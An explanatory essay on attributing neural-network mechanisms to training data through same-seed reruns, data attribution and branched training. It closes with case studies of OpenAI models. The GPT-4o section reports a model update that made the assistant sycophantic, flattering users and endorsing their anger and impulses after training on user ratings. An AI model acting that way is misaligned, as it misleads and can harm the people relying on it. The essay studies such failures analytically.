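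| Copies of the old value | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sign fraction | 0.479 | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.962 | 0.879 |

Each average comes from 15 networks instead of three, so more of the luck cancels out. The rise from 3 copies to 12 is also large compared with the luck that remains. At 3 copies, the three seeds averaged 0.270, 0.538 and 0.630. At 12 copies, the overall average was 0.962. Since a sign fraction can't exceed 1, every seed must have averaged at least 0.886 at 12 copies, which is higher than any seed's average at 3.

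The finer steps are less certain, because one seed falls between 5 and 8 copies and most of the drop at 16 comes from a single seed.

The trend is also a different kind of claim from the verdicts. It is that more copies of the old value make networks that favour rare values more likely. Each verdict instead assigns one kind of network to a setting, so there may be no correct verdict if the setting produces both kinds. Training with a hundred more seeds in the most extreme setting would show how often it produces each kind, and a statement of those frequencies would be a legitimate general claim.

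Liao and Liang explain the variation by the fact that the two rules have exactly the same loss on every training document, so the objective doesn't favor either. They conclude that "the corpus fixes when a mechanism appears, not which one". That seems too strong given their own table, where the number of copies appears to change the probability of each kind of network, even though it doesn't determine which kind a run will produce.

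Their evidence about timing is more consistent. The ability to look up the right item formed, on average over the five distances, after roughly 4,200 to 6,100 steps with 3 copies, 1,700 to 2,700 with 5, and 700 to 1,200 with 8. These ranges across the three seeds don't overlap.

The differences in timing could have caused a detection error. Before a network can look anything up, it tends to copy whatever value stands at a fixed distance from the end of the document. In 32 of the 75 runs, the test gave a sign fraction below 0.20 at the last measurement before the change, as if the network strongly favoured frequent values. If a lab tested every network at step 2,000, it would test most 3-copy networks before the change and most 16-copy networks after it. The comparison would then show an effect of repetition even if the mature networks were all alike.

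Liao and Liang guard against this by first checking that a network can look items up, but the check isn't always enough. One network passed it at step 5,000, had sign fractions between 0.23 and 0.36 until step 10,000, and then rose to 0.86 by step 12,000, with perfect accuracy throughout.

### From many runs to one network

With enough seeds and a sound test, comparisons like these support a general claim about the seeds and contexts that the lab sampled, but the claim may not extend to other contexts. Li and colleagues found that weight decay made the nesting rule more common in two-layer networks and less common in three-layer ones, so weight decay is a mixed cause of the rule in Eells' sense.

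We can infer much less from the claim about any one network. Someone who receives a network from Liao and Liang's most extreme setting and knows only the recipe can't tell whether it favours rare or frequent values. They can test it to find out, but they can't infer from the trend whether the repeated statements made the difference, since some networks favour rare values even with only three copies.

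The rates come closest to settling the question when M almost never forms under the contrast recipe. If, say, 80% of Qin and colleagues' runs with centre-embedded sentences follow the hierarchical rule, and at most 5.8% would without them, the probability of necessity for those sentences is at least about 0.93.

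## What does rerunning a single training run show?

When a lab has one network with an induction head and wants to know whether the repeated passages made the difference, the most direct test is to train the same network again without them. In the notation for seeds, the lab already knows that M(R, s) = 1, and the rerun gives it M(R0, s). A *same-seed rerun* has four steps:

1. The lab saves the random choices of the original run: the initial weights, the order of the texts, and the units that dropout switched off at each step.
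2. It repeats the run with nothing changed, to check that the same network comes out.
3. It replaces the second copy of every repeated passage with fresh text and trains again with the saved choices.
4. It tests the new network for M, at the same step and with the same threshold as before.

If the new network has no head, the passages pass the but-for test for this seed. If it has one, the passages weren't necessary, though they may still have produced the original head before a backup cause could.

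Recording the seed often isn't enough to keep the rest of a run the same. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence, so one extra draw shifts all the later ones. If the code that picks the fresh text shares a sequence with the code for dropout, picking the text changes the dropout for the rest of the run. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, recommend a separate, named sequence for each purpose, all derived from one root seed. They also recommend storing the exact order of the examples, with a checksum so that anyone can confirm two runs used the same order.

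### What counts as the same seed?

Some changes leave no obvious way to keep the random choices the same. Suppose a lab trains on six texts in batches of two and wants to know what text A contributed. Here are four ways to rerun the training without A:

| Rule | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | D, B | F, A | C, E |
| Leave A's place empty | D, B | F | C, E |
| Put another text in A's place | D, B | F, X | C, E |
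| Close the gap | D, B | F, C | E |
| Shuffle the other five with the same seed number | C, E | B, F | D |

Leaving the place empty changes the content of only one batch, though the lab still has to decide whether F then counts as much as before or twice as much. Closing the gap changes every batch from that point on. Shuffling again changes the whole order, so apart from the initial weights, this rerun is no closer to the original than a run with a new seed.

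Each rule defines a different counterfactual, so the rules can give different answers that are all correct. Leaving A's place empty shows what would have happened if the network had learned nothing from A, while filling it with X shows what would have happened if the network had learned from X instead. For the fictional lab, the contrast recipe R0 partly determines which rule applies, because it replaces each second copy with fresh text of the same length.

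But R0 doesn't specify which fresh text to use. Suppose the lab trains this seed with each of ten sets of fresh text, and a head forms with three of them. M(R0, s) then has no single value unless the seed also determines the text. The lab can still report that the passages made the difference compared with seven of the ten replacements.

Runs are harder to match when the architecture changes, because the two networks have different numbers of weights. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (Keskin, 2026) compared two versions of a simulated network of 2,000 neurons that communicate in brief spikes. One version had 40 extra neurons with their own connection to the output. For each of 50 seeds, Keskin trained both versions from identical initial weights in the part they shared. The match was partial because the extra neurons' weights had no counterpart in the smaller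 network, so those weights were part of the change under study.

With the extra neurons, 49 of the 50 networks learned a simple classification task, compared with 35 without them. Fifteen seeds failed without the extra neurons, and at most one of those also failed with them. So 14 or 15 of the 49 successes depended on the extra neurons, and the other 34 or 35 networks would have learned the task anyway. These results show an effect on task success, which is a behaviour rather than a mechanism.

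### Does the same run come out the same twice?

The second step of a rerun, repeating the run unchanged, can fail because rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in training, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A difference in the last digit of one weight then affects every later update.

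Labs can often force a fixed order. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also advise them to keep the same software versions and divide the work among processors the same way. Some operations remain unpredictable on some hardware, and in that case they recommend repeating each run and reporting how much the results vary.

Reruns sometimes match exactly, as Liao and Liang's did. It is less clear whether Keskin's did. When Keskin retrained the first 25 seeds without the extra neurons, two failed, and both had also failed in an earlier repeat. Keskin concludes that failure is reproducible and depends on the seed. But the main experiment had 15 failures among 50 seeds, so if every seed kept its result, 13 of the other 25 must have failed. Seed numbers are arbitrary, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 700 times. Either something else differed between the two halves of the experiment,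 or the reruns didn't reproduce the original results as closely as Keskin believes.

A perfectly repeatable run can still be sensitive to tiny changes. Suppose the lab deletes one comma from one text and the induction head no longer forms. By the but-for test, the comma was a cause of the head in this network. That is correct, but it makes the result for the repeated passages much less interesting, because almost any change might have prevented the head.

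The lab can check for this with *placebo reruns*, which change something that has nothing to do with repetition, such as swapping a few ordinary texts for similar ones. It can also rerun the seed without the passages several times, using different fresh text. Here are invented results for two networks that both have a head:

| | Head forms after a placebo change | Head forms without the passages |
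|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Network 2 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The head depends on the passages in network 1, but on nearly everything in network 2. A lab that reran network 2's training only once, without the passages, would probably have seen the head disappear and attributed the head to the passages.

These counts are also probabilities, but over small disturbances of one run instead of over all seeds. People who ask why this network has a head probably want to know something closer to these probabilities than to the strict singular claim.

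### Does data attribution explain a recipe or a model?

Each rerun tests one change, so testing every text separately would take millions of reruns. Researchers in data attribution try to predict the results without doing the reruns, and they have distinguished singular from general causal claims more explicitly than researchers in any other field.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that earlier methods predict how a *new* model would behave, on average, if someone trained it on different data. People often want to know how a *specific* model would have behaved. Let w list how much each training example counts, with 0 for an example that the lab removes. Let f(w) be some measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a test sentence, and let f̂(w) be the prediction. The average squared error over the randomness of training then has two parts:

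$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]$$

The first part is the *reducible error*, which a better method could remove. The second is the *irreducible error*, which no method can remove because it comes from the variation between runs on the same data. In the fictional lab, 20% of seeds produce a network with a head under R0. If f is 1 for a network with a head and 0 for one without, the best prediction for an unknown seed is 0.2, and the irreducible error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

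Ilyas and Engstrom's *single-model* setting fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Nothing random remains, so the irreducible error is zero, and a method could in principle predict the result of every same-seed rerun. They also note that predicting specific models is harder than predicting the average over seeds. Anyone who could predict every specific model perfectly could average those predictions to get the recipe's behaviour, but a perfect prediction of the average wouldn't reveal what any specific model would do.

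MAGIC, their method, starts from a small change instead of a removal. It calculates how much f would change if one example counted for slightly more or less, and extends that effect in a straight line:

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

Here f(**1**) is the measurement for the actual model, which was trained with every example at weight 1. To get the derivatives, MAGIC works backwards through the saved states of the run. At each step it calculates how a small change in an example's weight would have altered the update, and how that would have altered the final measurement. It then adds up these effects over all the steps. Setting w_i to 0 predicts the result of removing example i while every other example stays in its original batch, which is the rule that leaves A's place empty.

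To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses on test examples. For a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight line fits less well further from the original run.

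If the earlier methods predict average behaviour, as Ilyas and Engstrom say, testing them on one specific model puts them at a disadvantage, which may explain some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25.

The method also requires training to be *smooth*, which means roughly that doubling a small change in the weight on an example doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Engineers can often find a smooth variant, but MAGIC then explains a model trained with that variant, not one already trained in the usual way.

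A simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting weights as the initial ones. The lab then can't attribute anything to the data in those steps, which would be a serious gap if that data had started to form a simpler head that the induction head relies on.

Explaining each measurement takes about three to five times as much computing as training the model, so the total depends on how many measurements the lab wants to explain. That is little computing for a question about one test sentence and every training text, but the total is large for thousands of test sentences.

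### From a loss to a mechanism

Ilyas and Engstrom predicted losses. Predicting whether an induction head forms is a different problem, for three reasons.

First, M is either present or absent, and a very small change in the weight on a text almost never changes which. The derivative is therefore almost always zero, and MAGIC would predict that no text matters. The lab would have to predict a graded score instead, such as the head's prefix-matching score, and compare the prediction with the threshold.

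Second, induction heads tend to form abruptly, and the score may drop just as abruptly when repeated passages are removed. Suppose the score is 0.9 in the actual network and the threshold is 0.5. If each repeated passage appears to contribute very little, the predicted score without any of them might be 0.8, still above the threshold. In a real rerun without them, the head might never start to form, and the score might be 0.05.

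Third, switching from R to R0 changes many of the training texts at once, whereas MAGIC's best results are for removing 1% of the data. MAGIC also reduces the weight on existing text without replacing it, although the lab could include the fresh text in the list of examples from the start with a weight of 0.

So the correlation of 0.96 for losses can't be assumed to hold for M. Before relying on such predictions, a lab would have to run the test for M on a few dozen real reruns and compare the results with the predictions.

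Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generalise the point in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* They argue that a question about influence is incomplete until it specifies the behaviour to explain, the intervention on the training example, and the *counterfactual training process* that turns the intervention into a new model. Two methods may rank the same examples differently because one of them is inaccurate or because they answer different questions.

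To separate the two explanations, they used a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could calculate the effects exactly. They then changed one of the three choices at a time:

- **Behaviour.** Examples ranked by their effect on the loss came out in a very different order from examples ranked by their effect on the score for the correct class.
- **Intervention.** Removing an example and increasing its weight gave different rankings.
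- **Training process.** One further update to the finished model and five further updates gave similar rankings. But the ranking after one update had almost nothing in common with the ranking for a model that settles into a new optimum.

Approximation error played no part in these disagreements.

For the induction head, the behaviour could be the prefix-matching score or the loss on repeated text, but only the score measures the mechanism. The intervention could be removing the passages or replacing them. The training process could be a rerun with the same seed, which gives evidence about the singular claim, or a set of runs with new seeds, which gives evidence about the general claim. It could also be extra training that starts from the finished network, but this gives evidence about neither claim, because a head may survive without the passages even if it could never have formed without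 them.

### Predicting the spread instead

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach to MAGIC and treat the randomness of training as part of what a method should predict. They study how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results over runs. They measure this influence in several ways, including the change in mean, the change in variance, and the *Wasserstein distance*, which reflects how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other.

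In one demonstration by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, networks learned to fit a curve through a set of points. Removing one point changed the average prediction at a test position more than removing any other did. Removing a different point hardly changed the average, but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. A method that measures only changes in the average would have missed the second point. They found similar examples among images of handwritten digits, and confirmed the predicted changes by retraining.

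This is attribution for general claims. It is useful when M has a graded score, because it can show that a change to the data splits the runs into two groups. If M is either present or absent, this kind of attribution adds no information beyond the success rate, because the rate determines the whole distribution.

A distribution, like a success rate, can stay the same while many individual runs change. If removing a text prevents a head from forming in ten seeds and lets one form in ten others, the text has no distributional influence, even though it made the difference in all 20 runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate the effect on each sampled run before they compare the distributions, so their method produces the information that a singular claim needs, although the distributional measure doesn't retain it.

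### Starting again from the middle

A lab doesn't have to go back to step 0. A branched run costs less and holds fixed everything that happened before the branch.

In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues branched training runs to study when the randomness of training stops mattering (*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*). They trained an image classifier to some step, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions and checked whether the blends made more errors than the copies. With standard image classifiers, blending no longer increased errors if the copies were made after an early stage of training. After that stage, the remaining randomness no longer determined which broad region of solutions the network reached.

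That result is about accuracy, so a lab that cares about induction heads has to test the copies for them.

Frankle and colleagues varied the randomness, but to learn what an ingredient did, a lab has to change the recipe and keep the randomness fixed. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis set out a protocol for this called *branch-and-hold*. The lab saves the complete training state at a chosen step and copies it into two branches. It changes one thing in one branch, gives both branches the same batches for a set number of steps, and compares them. It then trains both to the end with ordinary random batches and compares them again. It repeats the procedure with several seeds and averages the differences.

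The complete state includes more than the weights. Most optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, called *momentum*, and a branch that starts without it has lost part of the run's history. If each step keeps a share β of the old average, the influence of a past gradient halves after

$$h = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log \beta}$$

steps. That is about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 69 for β = 0.99. Other parts of the history can last much longer, such as the order in which the sampler will deliver the remaining examples.

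Branch-and-hold is designed to estimate average effects. Because the two branches eventually get different batches, the difference between any one pair at the end of training combines the effect of the change with the effect of chance differences between the batches. A lab that wants to explain one particular network should keep the batches the same until the end, so that one branch reproduces that network.

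The result can also depend on the step at which the run is changed. In another experiment, Keskin started each seed with the 40 extra neurons and removed them at different points in training. With one seed, the network learned the task when the neurons were removed at the start or after 10 epochs, but failed when they were removed after 5. With another, it learned the task when they were removed at the start or after 5 epochs, but failed when they were removed after 10 or 25. Keskin suggests that the rest of the network comes to depend on the extra neurons for a while, although these are only two of about a dozen seeds.

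If the pattern is real, there is no single answer to whether either seed needed the extra neurons, because both could do without them from the start but not if they were removed at the wrong moment. Similarly, replacing the repeated passages with fresh text from step 2,000 onward would show whether this network's head needed the *later* passages, but not whether it needed any passages at all.

### When a model makes its own training data

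So far, changing one text has left the other texts unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards for its own actions, so changing one episode also changes what the model does next and what it can learn from later. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two ways to imagine a run in which one episode had no effect. *Replay* keeps all the later episodes as they were, while *recollection* lets the altered model act and gather new ones.

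Rege's example is a learner that repeatedly chooses between two levers. It pulls lever 1 with probability θ. After a reward from lever 1, it updates θ by the rule

$$\text{logit}(\theta) \leftarrow \text{logit}(\theta) + \frac{\eta\, w}{\theta}, \qquad \text{logit}(\theta) = \log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

where η is the learning rate and w is the weight on that round. Normally w is 1. Setting it to 0 means that the learner observed the reward but didn't learn from it.

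Suppose that lever 1 always pays, lever 2 never does, θ starts at 0.5 and η is 1. In the actual run, the learner pulls lever 1 twice. Here is what happens to θ if the learner doesn't learn from the first round:

| | θ after round 1 | θ after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Round 1 ignored, round 2 replayed | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Round 1 ignored, round 2 played afresh | 0.50 | 0.88 or 0.50, equally likely |

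Measured by replay, the first round raised the final value of θ by 0.08. A learner that learned nothing from round 1 pulls lever 1 in round 2 only half the time, so its final θ averages 0.69, while the original learner would average 0.95 if it played round 2 again. The effect measured by recollection is the difference, 0.26. It is more than three times as large as the replay estimate because it includes the first round's effect on the chance of a second reward.

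Rege gives another example in which the two measures have opposite signs. He also proves that, in general, no number of replays is enough to work out the recollection effect. There is an exception if the learner affects its later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the original learner had some chance of taking every action that the altered learner would take. The lab can then reweight the recorded episodes and use them in place of new ones.

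Even collecting the episodes again gives only an average, because the new episodes involve new chance events. In a simulated environment, a lab could fix those events too and get a definite answer for one run. That isn't possible if the rewards come directly from people, since nobody can know how users would have rated answers the model never gave them.

### Models that are too costly to retrain

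The developer of a large commercial model may never fully rerun a training run, but it still has to explain what went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's first explanation was a plain singular claim. The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that GPT-4o became overly supportive "as a result" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on OpenAI's forum). Its longer account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more cautious. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's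 memory of users, and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part", and it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The evidence supports the claim that the update as a whole made this model more sycophantic than the previous version, but it doesn't show which changes were responsible. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. But by its own account, none of its tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy, so a change could have passed its test and still made the model more sycophantic on its own.

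Testing the claim that the changes did harm in combination takes more runs. Three changes can be present or absent in eight combinations, and the previous version, the three separate tests and the final update cover five of these. The remaining three combinations each leave out only one change, and those are the but-for tests. To find out whether the model would have been sycophantic without the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have had to train it with only the other two changes, and its account mentions no such run.

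Such a run would have been much cheaper than retraining GPT-4o from scratch, because the update changed only the later stages of training, in which OpenAI fine-tunes an existing base model on good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. Repeating those stages without one reward signal would be a branched run from the base model. The model would produce new answers during the run, so this would be recollection, provided an automatic system trained on past ratings could score them.

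OpenAI gave a better-documented account of why its models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit mainly to the training of a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By those figures, responses with the personality averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions of goblins as responses without it.

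There is also evidence from the training itself. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI compared answers the model produced during reinforcement learning and found that one reward signal scored answers with creature words higher than otherwise similar answers without them. OpenAI also found many of these words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5, which fits its explanation that the models' own rewarded outputs spread the habit through later training.

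This is evidence for a chain of steps of the kind Cartwright describes, and it makes a much stronger case than the account of sycophancy does. It supports the claim that the reward signal helped produce the habit in these models. It doesn't show that the habit would have been absent without the signal, since the fine-tuning data may have been enough to sustain it in GPT-5.5.

The later decline in mentions doesn't settle that either. Mentions fell when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but if two thirds of them came from that setting, withdrawing it would have reduced them even with the model's weights unchanged. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data, so either change could explain a decline in the next model. Repeating the reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint without the signal, but with unfiltered data, would separate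 their effects.

Both accounts explain patterns in a model's answers. To make a claim about a mechanism, OpenAI would have to find one in the network and then test for it in the rerun, in addition to counting mentions of goblins.
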